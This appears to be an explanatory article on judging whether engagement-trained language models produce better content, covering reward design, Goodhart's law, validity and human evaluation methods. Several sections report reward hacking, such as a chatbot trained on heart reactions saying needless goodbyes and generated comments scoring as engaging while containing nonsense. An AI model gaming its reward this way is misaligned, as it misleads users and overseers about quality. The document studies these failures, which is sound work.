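# How to evaluate the quality of content from a model trained only on engagement

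## Engagement as a training reward, and why it cannot grade itself

A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next fragment, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Developers usually train it further to make its output more useful, safer or more pleasant to read. Some now base this second stage on engagement, meaning users' likes, replies, reposts, emoji reactions and continued conversations. The training shifts the model's output towards whatever draws more of these reactions, or whatever a formula predicts would draw them. Engagement figures alone therefore cannot show whether the content has also become better by criteria fixed in advance, such as accuracy, clarity or usefulness.

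### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it tries and adjusting it to score higher. Nathan Lambert's 2026 textbook, the RLHF Book, explains this with a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. It earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and no points otherwise. Over many rounds, it learns a simple rule, which is to run the heater only if the temperature is too low. The points are the reward, the number that training tries to raise, and the rule is the policy. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Training raises the probability of replies that scored well.

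Scoring is the hard part, because people can't grade millions of replies by hand during training. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which reply a person would prefer. The reward model gives each reply a single score, which is used as the reward.

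Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from before this training, called the reference policy. They measure how far the new policy has drifted from it using KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every reply the same probability. It grows quickly when the new policy favours text that the old one would almost never have written. Most training runs subtract a penalty for this drift from the reward, because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data.

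### Why developers use engagement

Human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect, while engagement data accumulates whenever people use a product. *ViCo* (2023), an early system for writing video comments, trained its reward model on like counts instead of manual annotation. *PopALM* (2024) did much the same for responses to social media posts, treating the response with more likes in each pair as the better one.

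Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a better argument than cost in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta. They point out that paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and that their judgements may not match what actual users want. So they trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, but a company with enough traffic can still collect plenty. Their training set held 100,000 loved replies, which at that rate represents something like 100 million messages.

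The objection to annotators is fair, but it only shows that their preferences are a proxy, a measurable quantity standing in for the one that matters. Hearts are a proxy too, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't claim to optimise true user satisfaction directly. Another Meta team kept the preferences of trained annotators as its main reward. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried five user signals, including whether the user wrote back within ten minutes, and found them noisy even after heavy filtering.

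### How Walter's reward works

The arithmetic is easier to see in a small system than in a production chatbot. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) built Walter, a prototype that writes posts about news articles for Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Its underlying model has half a billion parameters and fits on a laptop. Krishnan and Evans report that training improved the quality of Walter's content, using a reward that came entirely from other people's engagement.

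The system first picks articles and then collects the posts that real users wrote about them. Each past post gets a raw score:

raw score = 9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes

Krishnan and Evans give reposts the most weight because they consider them the strongest endorsement. A post with 3 reposts, 2 replies and 10 likes scores (3 × 9) + (2 × 4) + (10 × 1) = 45.

Ten likes mean more for an account with 1,000 followers than for one with 100,000, so the next step subtracts the average raw score of the author's last five posts containing links. If that average is 30 for the author in the example, the post's adjusted score is 45 − 30 = 15. If an author has no earlier posts with links, the baseline is zero.

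The system then rescales these net scores so that the lowest in the collection becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the lowest is −30 and the highest is 20, the example post gets a weight of (15 + 30) / (20 + 30) = 0.9.

These weights belong to posts that people have already written. To score a new post from the model, software converts the text of that post and of each past post into lists of 384 numbers that represent their meaning. It then measures how closely the new post's list points in the same direction as each past post's list, with 1 for an identical direction. It multiplies each similarity by the past post's weight, and the highest product is the new post's score. A new post with a similarity of 0.8 to the example post, which has a weight of 0.9, scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, unless another past post gives a higher product.

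Training compares that number with the rewards of other posts about the same article. Walter writes eight posts per article, subtracts their average reward from each post's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the eight rewards average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.16, a post that earned 0.72 is two standard deviations above the average, so training makes posts like it more likely.

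A single outlier can distort the rescaled weights. Adding one viral post with a net score of 5,000 to the collection drops the example post's weight from 0.9 to about 0.009. A new post that closely resembles the example then gets almost no reward from the match, while a post with a similarity of 0.1 to the viral one gets a reward of 0.1. The paper's implementation guide also contains a template with a different formula, which adds 50 to the net score and divides by 100, with a floor of 0.1 and no ceiling. With that formula, the example post's weight is 0.65 and the new post gets a reward of 0.52. Anyone who wants to reproduce the reward needs to know which formula produced the paper's results.

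Either formula rewards posts for resembling popular posts, and a popular post may not be good. Even when it is, a post that resembles it may lack whatever made it good. For example, two posts about the same article, one with the right figure and one with the wrong figure, will probably have very similar lists of 384 numbers. Walter also deducts points for copying the prompt, for repetition and for writing nearly the same post eight times, but no deduction depends on whether the post describes the article correctly. No Bluesky user sees the new posts during training, because Krishnan and Evans wanted to avoid thousands of live trials, so a higher reward does not even establish higher engagement.

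### What moves engagement besides quality

Krishnan and Evans acknowledge that engagement is a noisy measure of quality. A post may fail because it is bad, but also because it went up at the wrong hour, the platform's ranking system showed it to few people, or few people care about the topic. It may succeed through controversy or manipulation. They list audience and time of day among the influences that remain after their baseline correction.

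The correction still favors accounts with large audiences because it subtracts an account's average instead of dividing by it. An account that averages 2,000 and gets 2,200 on a slightly better day has a net score of 200, while an account that averages 5 and triples that to 15 with its best post of the year has a net score of 10.

*ViCo* plots average likes against the number of days between a video's release and the comment, and removes the effect of timing before building training pairs. Walter's baseline does not correct for timing. The system partly controls for topic by gathering several people's posts about the same article, but the rescaling covers all past posts, so a post about a popular subject still tends to carry more weight. Controversy can also raise a post's score, because the formula gives four points for every reply, whether it thanks the author or points out that the post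 is false.

Chat products have a similar problem. Han and colleagues found that Love reactions cluster in emotional and personal conversations and often mark a friendly goodbye. Their reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely react with Love when a chatbot refuses a request. It was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

### The circularity

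Training on engagement searches for the policy with the highest engagement. If engagement rises, the training worked, but we can't infer from the rise whether quality improved, stayed the same or fell, because competent training would raise engagement in all three cases. Higher engagement is evidence about quality only if the two still move together in the trained model's output. No amount of engagement data can establish that by itself, because the claim is about how engagement relates to quality.

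A developer may have good evidence that popular posts were better than unpopular ones before training began, but that evidence may not hold afterwards. It describes text by human authors or an earlier model, none of which an optimiser had selected for engagement. Training changes which texts appear by selecting those with high E, including texts whose E is high for reasons unrelated to Q.

A simple model gives a sense of how much this can matter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both following a bell curve. The expected true gain is then the proxy gain multiplied by

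Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and everything else that drives engagement vary equally, a post 10 points above average on the proxy is on average 5 points above average in quality. If everything else has nine times the variance, the figure is 1 point. This is the mild case, in which more engagement always brings at least a little more quality.

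*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews mathematical work on how the correlation between proxy and goal changes as selection becomes extreme. The result depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how often very large values occur. When the goal has the heavier tail, hard selection on the proxy keeps improving the goal. As the error's tail becomes heavier than the goal's, the correlation first shrinks towards zero, at which point further optimisation is useless, and in worse cases it turns negative, so that raising the proxy lowers the goal. Social media engagement includes rare, enormous values that may owe little to the quality of the text, which is a reason to take the bad cases seriously. Krishnan and Evans do not measure which case applies to Walter, and E alone cannot show it because E would rise in all of them.

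*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, checks a proxy reward by computing its correlation with the true reward over a moving window of training. The correlation stays near 1 when the proxy is working and drifts to zero or below when it is failing. A developer who has recorded only engagement cannot run this check, because it also requires a measure of the true reward.

None of this is a problem for a developer whose stated goal is engagement. Nie and colleagues define their goal as more engagement and test for it on randomly assigned users, so for them a rise in E is success. The reasoning becomes circular when somebody reports the same rise as an improvement in quality. Krishnan and Evans come close to building this circularity into their definitions. They describe engagement as feedback on the quality of content, and the policy's task is to maximise "expected true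 quality" from that feedback alone.

### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and over-optimisation

The RLHF Book recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's observation, made about monetary policy, that a reliable statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to AI benchmarks and adds that the score increasingly measures the optimisation process itself. Likes may once have indicated something about a post, but after a model is trained on them, they mostly measure how well the training went.

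Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a thermostat rewarded for its sensor reading could get full points in a freezing room by warming the sensor. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens in language models. Early in training, a high proxy reward correlates with real quality. Stronger optimisation then pushes the policy towards kinds of text that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where surface features dominate the score.

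Han and colleagues found a clear example when they trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions, and gave each version at least a million live prompts. The version with the heaviest weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 28%, from roughly 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. It also said goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a Love reaction, and the share of replies with that word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn, to users who had shown no sign of leaving. Its score from a separate helpfulness reward model fell by 16%, compared with 4% for a version with a third of the weight on Love reactions. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Walter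 also found an unintended route to reward, when an early training run collapsed into identical, safe posts.

Over-optimisation means training so hard on a proxy that the thing it is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. The RLHF Book explains that an over-optimised model does get better at the proxy, even on new examples, and that the problem is the proxy itself. Testing on new prompts therefore does not detect over-optimisation if the responses are scored with the same proxy.

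Gao and colleagues measured the effect by letting a large reward model play the part of the human public. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, smaller proxy reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers optimised against the proxies while keeping track of the gold score. The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score rose and then fell. For the simplest form of optimisation, which generates many replies and keeps the one with the best proxy score, the gold score followed

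R = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α / 2β, and by d = α / β the whole gain has gone. Nothing in the proxy score marks the peak.

How far a developer can safely optimize against a proxy depends partly on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit that data places on the gain by only about 40%. The same pattern held when they added random noise to the comparisons,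 so that the better reply sometimes lost. Unlike random noise, likes also consistently favour large accounts and good posting hours, and collecting more likes does not remove that bias.

The same thing has happened in a live product. When Nie and colleagues used their reward model to compare a new version's replies with the old version's, the new version usually won 50% to 65% of comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from user traffic. But in the live test, its engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engaged, fell by 2.9%, and the share of users engaging hardly changed. So the higher win rate did not mean more engagement, quite apart from whether its replies were better. There was one warning before the test, since version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons on a second set of prompts, from internal testers. The team now treats win rates above 65% as a danger sign, though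 that threshold is based on a handful of releases.

The researchers could locate the peak in the laboratory experiments because they had built the gold score themselves. A developer with real users has no gold score and must get a second measurement from another source. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists what a finished system needs beyond a high reward-model score, and the first item is human judgements held out from training.

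## Stating the quality claim and choosing independent measures

A second measurement helps only if the developer has first decided what it should measure, and "quality improved" doesn't specify that. A post can become more accurate but harder to follow, or clearer but less complete. A developer who waits for the results before deciding which of these changes counts as an improvement can pick whichever measure went up.

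### Turning "better" into a testable sentence

Suppose the developer of a system like Walter announces that engagement training "made our posts better". A version that could turn out to be false might read:

> The trained model and the reference policy each write posts about English-language news articles published after training ended. Per hundred posts, the trained model writes at least five more than the reference policy that are fully supported by the source article, and at least five more whose main point adult Bluesky users can state correctly after one reading.

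This version has two criteria, accuracy and clarity, and a standard for meeting each. It covers one kind of content and one group of readers, since a post that is clear to an economist may confuse most other people. It compares the trained model with the reference policy, with both writing about the same articles, to isolate the effect of the training. The trained model could beat another company's weaker model even if engagement training had contributed nothing.

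The developer has to judge the smallest difference that matters, which here is five posts per hundred. A reader who sees ten of these posts a day would see one fewer unsupported post every two days after a five-point gain, and one fewer every ten days after a one-point gain. A medical news service might care about the smaller gain, while a celebrity gossip account might not. The developer should choose the figure before seeing any results, because a large enough test will detect differences too small for readers to notice.

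*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a procedure from the social sciences for turning a loose idea into a number. Evaluators start with everything people might mean by the quality of a post. They narrow that down to an explicit definition and tie it to things they can observe, such as statements that the article contradicts. Then they build the instrument, including the annotators' guidelines and the rule for combining their answers, and apply it to a sample of posts. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the loose idea to the instrument, so nobody can tell exactly what the number measures. Writing the definition down separately also lets more people challenge it. A journalist can object, without reading any scoring code, that a definition of accuracy ignores misleading omissions.

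*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare language models. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the test measured its target, and only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Bean and colleagues recommend stating what a definition leaves out and measuring its components separately. For example, scoring accuracy and clarity separately prevents a gain in one from hiding a loss in the other.

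Even a well-worded claim covers only what it names. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a test result rarely supports an important conclusion in one step. Evaluators extend the result to new cases, tasks and settings, and each extension needs its own evidence. For example, showing that a model writes more accurate posts about news articles would not show that it writes more accurate health advice.

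### Construct validity

Quality is what social scientists call a construct, something researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status. Income is an easy stand-in for it, but ranks a wealthy artist with a small income too low. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the construct and not something else.

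A measure also has to be reliable, giving similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe how a statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random error of this sort to reliability and systematic error to validity. A reliable measure can still be invalid. For example, a model's average like count might hardly vary from month to month and still be a poor indicator of whether its posts are true.

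Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and using likes to measure a news post's quality illustrates four of them. Likes have some face validity, meaning they look like a plausible measure, since people do like good posts. They do worse on content validity, which requires a measure to cover every relevant part of the construct, because a reader can like a post without opening the article. Convergent validity would require likes to agree with measures that researchers have already validated, perhaps fact-checkers' error counts. Discriminant validity would require likes not to vary with things unrelated to quality, but they vary with audience size and posting time.

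Likes would have predictive validity if they predicted something outside the measure, such as how well readers answer questions about the article. They would have hypothesis validity if they supported what people already believe about good posts, for instance that writers who read the article write better posts than writers who saw only the headline. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people use the measure, such as Meta's chatbot saying needless goodbyes.

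Construct validity is "always a matter of degree", as Jacobs and Wallach write, so no measure fully passes all of these tests, and the evaluator has to build a case for the measure and look for its weakest part. With engagement, the weakest part is often convergent validity, because measures that agree may share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with COMPAS, a system US courts have used to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS counts a new arrest as a new offence. Its scores would probably agree with those of other systems that count arrests, but that agreement would be falsely reassuring, because all of them miss crimes that lead to no arrest and include arrests of innocent people.

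### An independence check

Checking an engagement reward against another engagement measure has the same problem. One way to judge how much a measure shares with the reward is to consider whether it would rise even if training had taught the policy only how to attract reactions. The table lists the measures from those that share the most with the reward to those that share the least.

| Measure | What it shares with the reward | What a gain would prove |
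|---|---|---|
| The training reward itself | Everything | The optimisation worked |
| The same reward model on new prompts | The scorer and all its errors | What the policy learned carries over to new prompts |
| A second model trained on the same signals | The signals and their biases | The gain does not depend on the quirks of one reward model |
| Live engagement | The question, and often the same users | Real users react more |
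| People asked which output is more engaging | The question | People outside the product also find the output more engaging |
| People rating stated criteria | Any surface features that sway both raters and users | Those raters judge the output better on those criteria |
| Later outcomes, such as facts retained or errors found | Little, if the outcome is not itself engagement | Readers learned more, or the text had fewer errors |

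In the imagined case, every measure down to the question about engagingness would rise, so none of them can distinguish better content from content that is only more attractive.

A student project at Stanford shows how little testing on new prompts helps. In *Engagement-based response generation for open-domain dialogue*, Peña and Nam scored real comments with DialogRPT, a Microsoft model that predicts which Reddit comments will attract votes and replies. They trained a small language model on the high-scoring ones, then used DialogRPT again to grade the new model's comments on 1,000 fresh test examples. DialogRPT rated these comments 15% more engaging than human ones, but when Peña and Nam read them, they found that some were nonsensical and some contained hate speech.

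Peña and Nam also measured how predictable the text was to a language model and how varied its vocabulary was. Neither measure uses engagement data, and the generated comments scored better than the human ones on both in almost all their experiments. So a measure can be independent of the reward and still fail to detect nonsense. Checking for independence rules out measures that cannot support a claim about quality, but the remaining measures still need evidence of validity.

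Replacing the scoring model with human raters doesn't help either if they answer the same question. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's internal activity to make it either warm and eager for a relationship or cool and formal, and randomly assigned participants to a version. After each conversation, participants rated it on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cooler ones. On helpfulness, the difference was 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

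The same people rated the same conversations, and the answer depended on the question. If Kirk and colleagues had asked only about engagingness, they would have had fresh human data from a large randomised trial and a clear result in favour of the warmer chatbot. Human raters have no special authority here. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on measurement with AI, argues that validation should not favour fallible humans over fallible machines, and that evidence can also come from instruments, administrative records or theory.

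Ratings on stated criteria are much better than likes as a measure of quality, but they share some of the same weaknesses. A confident tone may impress a rater as easily as it impresses a user, and a rater who doesn't check the article can't spot a wrong figure. Later outcomes avoid much of this. A developer could show people posts from both models and test them the next day on what the articles said, or have fact-checkers count the errors. But some later outcomes still measure engagement, as likes do, such as whether a user returns after a month.

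### Chai Research's chatbots

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), an early chatbot study, relied on that kind of outcome. It studied Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot, which was not itself trained on the reward, usually produced four candidate replies at each turn. A separate reward model scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one.

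The reward model learned from whether users continued the conversation, whether they pressed a button to get a different reply, and how many stars, from one to four, they gave a reply when the app asked. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back at all. Such signals are plentiful. Chai Research, the company behind the app, reported more than 70 million replies a day, of which users retried about 20%.

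Irvine and colleagues judged success by mean conversation length (the average number of messages a user sends per session) and retention (the share of new users still active on day 30). Chai Research calls retention its "north star metric" and treats conversation length as an easier-to-measure approximation. In live tests, adding a reward model raised conversation length by up to 70% and retention by up to 30% compared with the same chatbot without one.

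The two measures did not always favour the same reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A developer who chose by conversation length would have picked the model that did worst on retention. Conversation length also changed for reasons unrelated to the text. When the team delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

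Irvine and colleagues set out to make chatbots engaging, and live comparisons with thousands of users are good evidence that they succeeded. But they report that more training data for the reward model brought "large improvements in response quality", when they had measured conversation length. They report no ratings of whether the replies were coherent or true, and no measure of whether users were better off after a month. The retention test used new users, but it still measured whether people kept using the product.

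Chai Research justifies avoiding hand labels by arguing that annotators find it harder to judge whether a reply is engaging than whether it is accurate or helpful. That is a fair argument for measuring engagement through behaviour, and an equally good one for asking annotators to judge accuracy and helpfulness, as a claim about quality would require.

### Does behaviour show what users value?

A defender of the Chai study could reply that people who freely come back for a month know what is good for them better than any panel of raters does. This argument relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. It has some merit, because what people say they like can be more high-minded than what they choose, and annotators judge conversations they would never have started.

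However, this argument doesn't apply to claims about accuracy. A reader can freely and consistently choose to like a false post because they believe it, so their choice isn't evidence that the post is true. Behaviour is a serious alternative to ratings only when the claim is that users value the content more or benefit more from it.

The difficulty with those claims is that people sometimes choose things they don't want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad.

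Their model gives each user an impulsive self, which grabs the next item whenever the current one hooks it, and a thoughtful self, whose interests count as the user's real ones. The expected session length and the expected net benefit to the user are

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item, W is what the user would gain by spending the time elsewhere, q is the chance after each item that the thoughtful self still wants more, and p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the second covers the overrun.

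If v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, the user reads five items and gets a benefit of 5. If the platform then finds content that holds the user's real interest for longer, raising q to 0.9, the session doubles to ten items and the benefit doubles to 10. If it instead keeps q at 0.8 and makes the content harder to stop reading, raising p to 5/6, the session also doubles to ten items, but the benefit falls to 0. Session length is the same in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to help its users, so the problem would remain even if the company had no interest in profit.

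Retention is better evidence than session length in this model, because the thoughtful self decides whether to visit and stays away if it expects a loss. But retention shows only that the user doesn't expect a loss. In the example, p could rise until the benefit fell from 5 to just above 0, and the user would keep coming back. If p rose any further, the user would quit, so engagement would climb steadily and then collapse.

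The floor also depends on users correctly judging what a visit will do for them, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do. Participants who talked to relationship-seeking chatbots became keener to seek AI companionship in future than those who talked to less relationship-seeking versions, but their emotional and social health was no better after four weeks. Across the trial, 23% of participants grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. A product team tracking return visits could easily mistake that pattern for satisfaction.

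Engagement still carries some information about value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to extract it from Twitter data. They treated value as a hidden quantity, assumed that a user who clicked "See less often" on a notification did not value it, and used a model to infer value from other actions. Starting from even odds, the model estimated a 65% chance that a user who clicked on a notification valued it, and a 93% chance for a user who replied.

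Those figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. A version that left out users' tendency to open a notification before clicking "See less often" gave a figure of 32% for a click, which would make a click a bad sign. Milli and colleagues also warn that people reply out of anger, and mark tweets as favourites to save them or to end a conversation. Because they expect value and engagement to differ, they decline to judge their measure by engagement figures and suggest comparing it with surveys about what users valued.

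People who work on ranking systems have reached a similar view. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), the report of a workshop on industry practice, names wider use of surveys about individual items and better proxies for item quality as the two most promising near-term strategies. The wording of these surveys matters as much as it did in the chatbot trial. People who answer "Was this post worth your time?" are judging the post's value, whereas "Would you like to see more posts like this?" comes close to measuring engagement again.

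## Collecting human ratings of held-out outputs

To test the claim about accuracy and clarity on Bluesky, people need to judge posts from both models on those criteria. The posts have to be held-out outputs, written from prompts the developer didn't use for training or for any decision during development. Most of the work comes before rating begins, and mistakes at that stage are hard to fix later.

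### Drawing prompts and generating outputs

In a system like Walter, each prompt is a news article. An article counts as held out only if the developer never used it to train the policy or the reward model, to choose between versions, or to adjust the instructions. A team that tries twenty versions on the same hundred articles and keeps the best one has fitted its choice to those articles, even if no training run included them. Articles published after training ended avoid most of this problem until someone uses them to pick a version. Nie and colleagues keep their evaluation conversations separate from their training conversations and regularly update the evaluation set.

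The developer should also draw the sample at random from everything the claim covers, because picking the articles with the most likes would tilt the test towards topics that already earn high rewards. One popular subject can still dominate a random sample, so Nie and colleagues capped each chat character at 3% of their conversations.

Both models then write about the same articles, with the same instructions, length limit, randomness setting and number of attempts. If the trained model wrote eight posts per article and software picked the one with the highest reward, while the reference policy wrote just one, any difference in the ratings might come from the picking rather than the training. Empty, garbled and cut-off posts stay in the sample, because users would have seen them too.

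### Hiding the source

The developer removes model names, account names, dates and engagement counts from the outputs, because raters may expect a new model to be better, or doubt their own judgment of a post if they see that it got 4,000 likes. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) also recommends shuffling the outputs so that their order doesn't reveal the model.

Raters can sometimes tell from the text itself which model wrote a post. If engagement training has taught a model to end every post with a question, raters will soon recognise its posts, and deleting the questions would change the content being tested. The developer can at least show raters some pairs of posts after they finish rating and ask which post in each pair came from the newer model. If they are right far more than half the time, their ratings may partly reflect their opinion of new models.

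### Choosing raters

The platform's users can say whether they understood a post and whether it told them anything useful. They are poor judges of accuracy unless they read the article, and they may share the tastes that produced the likes.

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are easier to recruit in large numbers and are good at spotting faults that are visible on the page. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check model outputs for ten kinds of error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the workers scored 0.94 on whether the model had refused a request, but only 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error, which takes time to find.

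Experts such as fact-checkers can judge accuracy and notice what a post leaves out, but they are expensive and may be bad at judging whether a post is clear to people who know less. For the Bluesky claim, it makes sense to have fact-checkers compare each post with its article and to test clarity on users. Each user reads a post once and writes down its main point, and a marker who doesn't know which model wrote the post decides whether the answer is right. This is better than asking users whether the post seemed clear, because it measures whether they understood it.

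### Writing criteria with examples

Raters who are asked only about overall quality must each decide what matters. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowd workers for an overall score from 1 to 5 and a different group to mark specific errors in the same outputs, then worked out how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a model could get noticeably less accurate with little drop in its overall score.

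Specific questions avoid this. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking with AI help, raters labelled each sentence of a text as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. A sentence counted as accurate only if every factual claim in it was accurate. Raters could also skip a sentence they couldn't assess, which is better than forcing them to guess.

Definitions need examples, especially borderline ones. Suppose an article reports that unemployment fell from 4.3% to 4.1%. "Unemployment falls to 4.1%" is supported, and "Unemployment falls by 4.1%" is wrong. Raters will disagree about wording like "Unemployment plunges" unless the guidelines cover it, and a model trained on engagement may well produce a lot of it.

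*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), a study of AI summaries of medical records, shows how to prepare raters. Three senior physicians first scored three example cases, which the seven raters then used as reference material in a live training session. The raters had practice days to ask questions and raise disagreements. Each then scored three more cases alone, and the team confirmed that the raters agreed before they started on the full set. Three cases allow only a rough check of agreement, but medical records are long. A developer evaluating short posts can use thirty or more.

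### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before collecting ratings, the developer writes down how many articles and raters to use, how to combine several ratings of the same article, which raters to exclude and which statistical test to run. Making these choices after seeing the ratings would give the developer many chances to find a flattering result. If a researcher makes ten independent comparisons of two equally good models at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

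The evaluation also needs a rule for posts that raters skip. If engagement training makes posts vaguer, raters may skip more of the trained model's posts because they contain nothing definite to check. Dropping those posts would leave only the model's clearer ones and make it look better than it is. Under the Bluesky claim, a post that a fact-checker can't confirm is not "fully supported", so it should count against the model that wrote it.

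*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, has a checklist for reporting human evaluations that includes the exact questions, the number of participants, where they came from, the qualifications they needed, an estimate of how large a difference the study could detect, a significance test and an analysis of the quality of the ratings.

### Measuring agreement

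That analysis usually starts with inter-rater agreement, which is how much more often raters give the same judgement of an item than they would by chance. The percentage of matching judgements is a poor measure of this. If 95% of posts are accurate, two raters who mark everything "accurate" without reading will agree every time.

A common correction is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

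α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement the researchers observed and Dₑ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when their labels have no relation to the items, and negative when they disagree more than chance would produce.

Take two raters who each label 100 posts. They both call 86 posts supported, both call 4 unsupported, and disagree about 10, so Dₒ is 0.10. Of their 200 labels, 182 are "supported" and 18 are "unsupported". Two labels drawn at random from that pile would differ with probability 2 × 182 × 18 / (200 × 199) = 0.165, which is Dₑ. Alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.165 = 0.39. If unsupported posts are more common, the same 90% raw agreement gives a very different figure:

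| Both "supported" | Both "unsupported" | Disagree | Raw agreement | Alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 4 | 10 | 90% | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Social scientists commonly treat an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.80 as enough for only tentative conclusions. Those thresholds don't apply to other statistics. Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues used, corrects for chance differently and stays high when one label is rare. Their AC1 of 0.64 for factual errors could correspond to a much lower alpha.

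Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On a numerical scale, it can also weight disagreements by size, usually by squaring the difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

A low alpha may mean that the guidelines are vague, that the raters are careless, or that people have different opinions of the posts. The developer has to read the disputed items to find out which. Some disagreement arises because raters often change their own scores when they see the same item again. *ConSiDERS* notes that they do so more often in the middle of a scale than at its ends. The developer can measure this effect by giving each rater a few repeated items. A high alpha shows only that the raters agree, and they may all be making the same mistake.

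### More raters or more prompts?

Averaging several ratings of the same post cancels out part of the random error. If ρ is the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between posts, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings as

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a single rating has a reliability of ρ = 0.3, it is mostly noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging three raters raises the reliability to 0.9/1.6 = 0.56, and averaging ten raises it to 3/3.7 = 0.81. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all ten raters trust a confident tone, averaging their ratings won't remove that bias.

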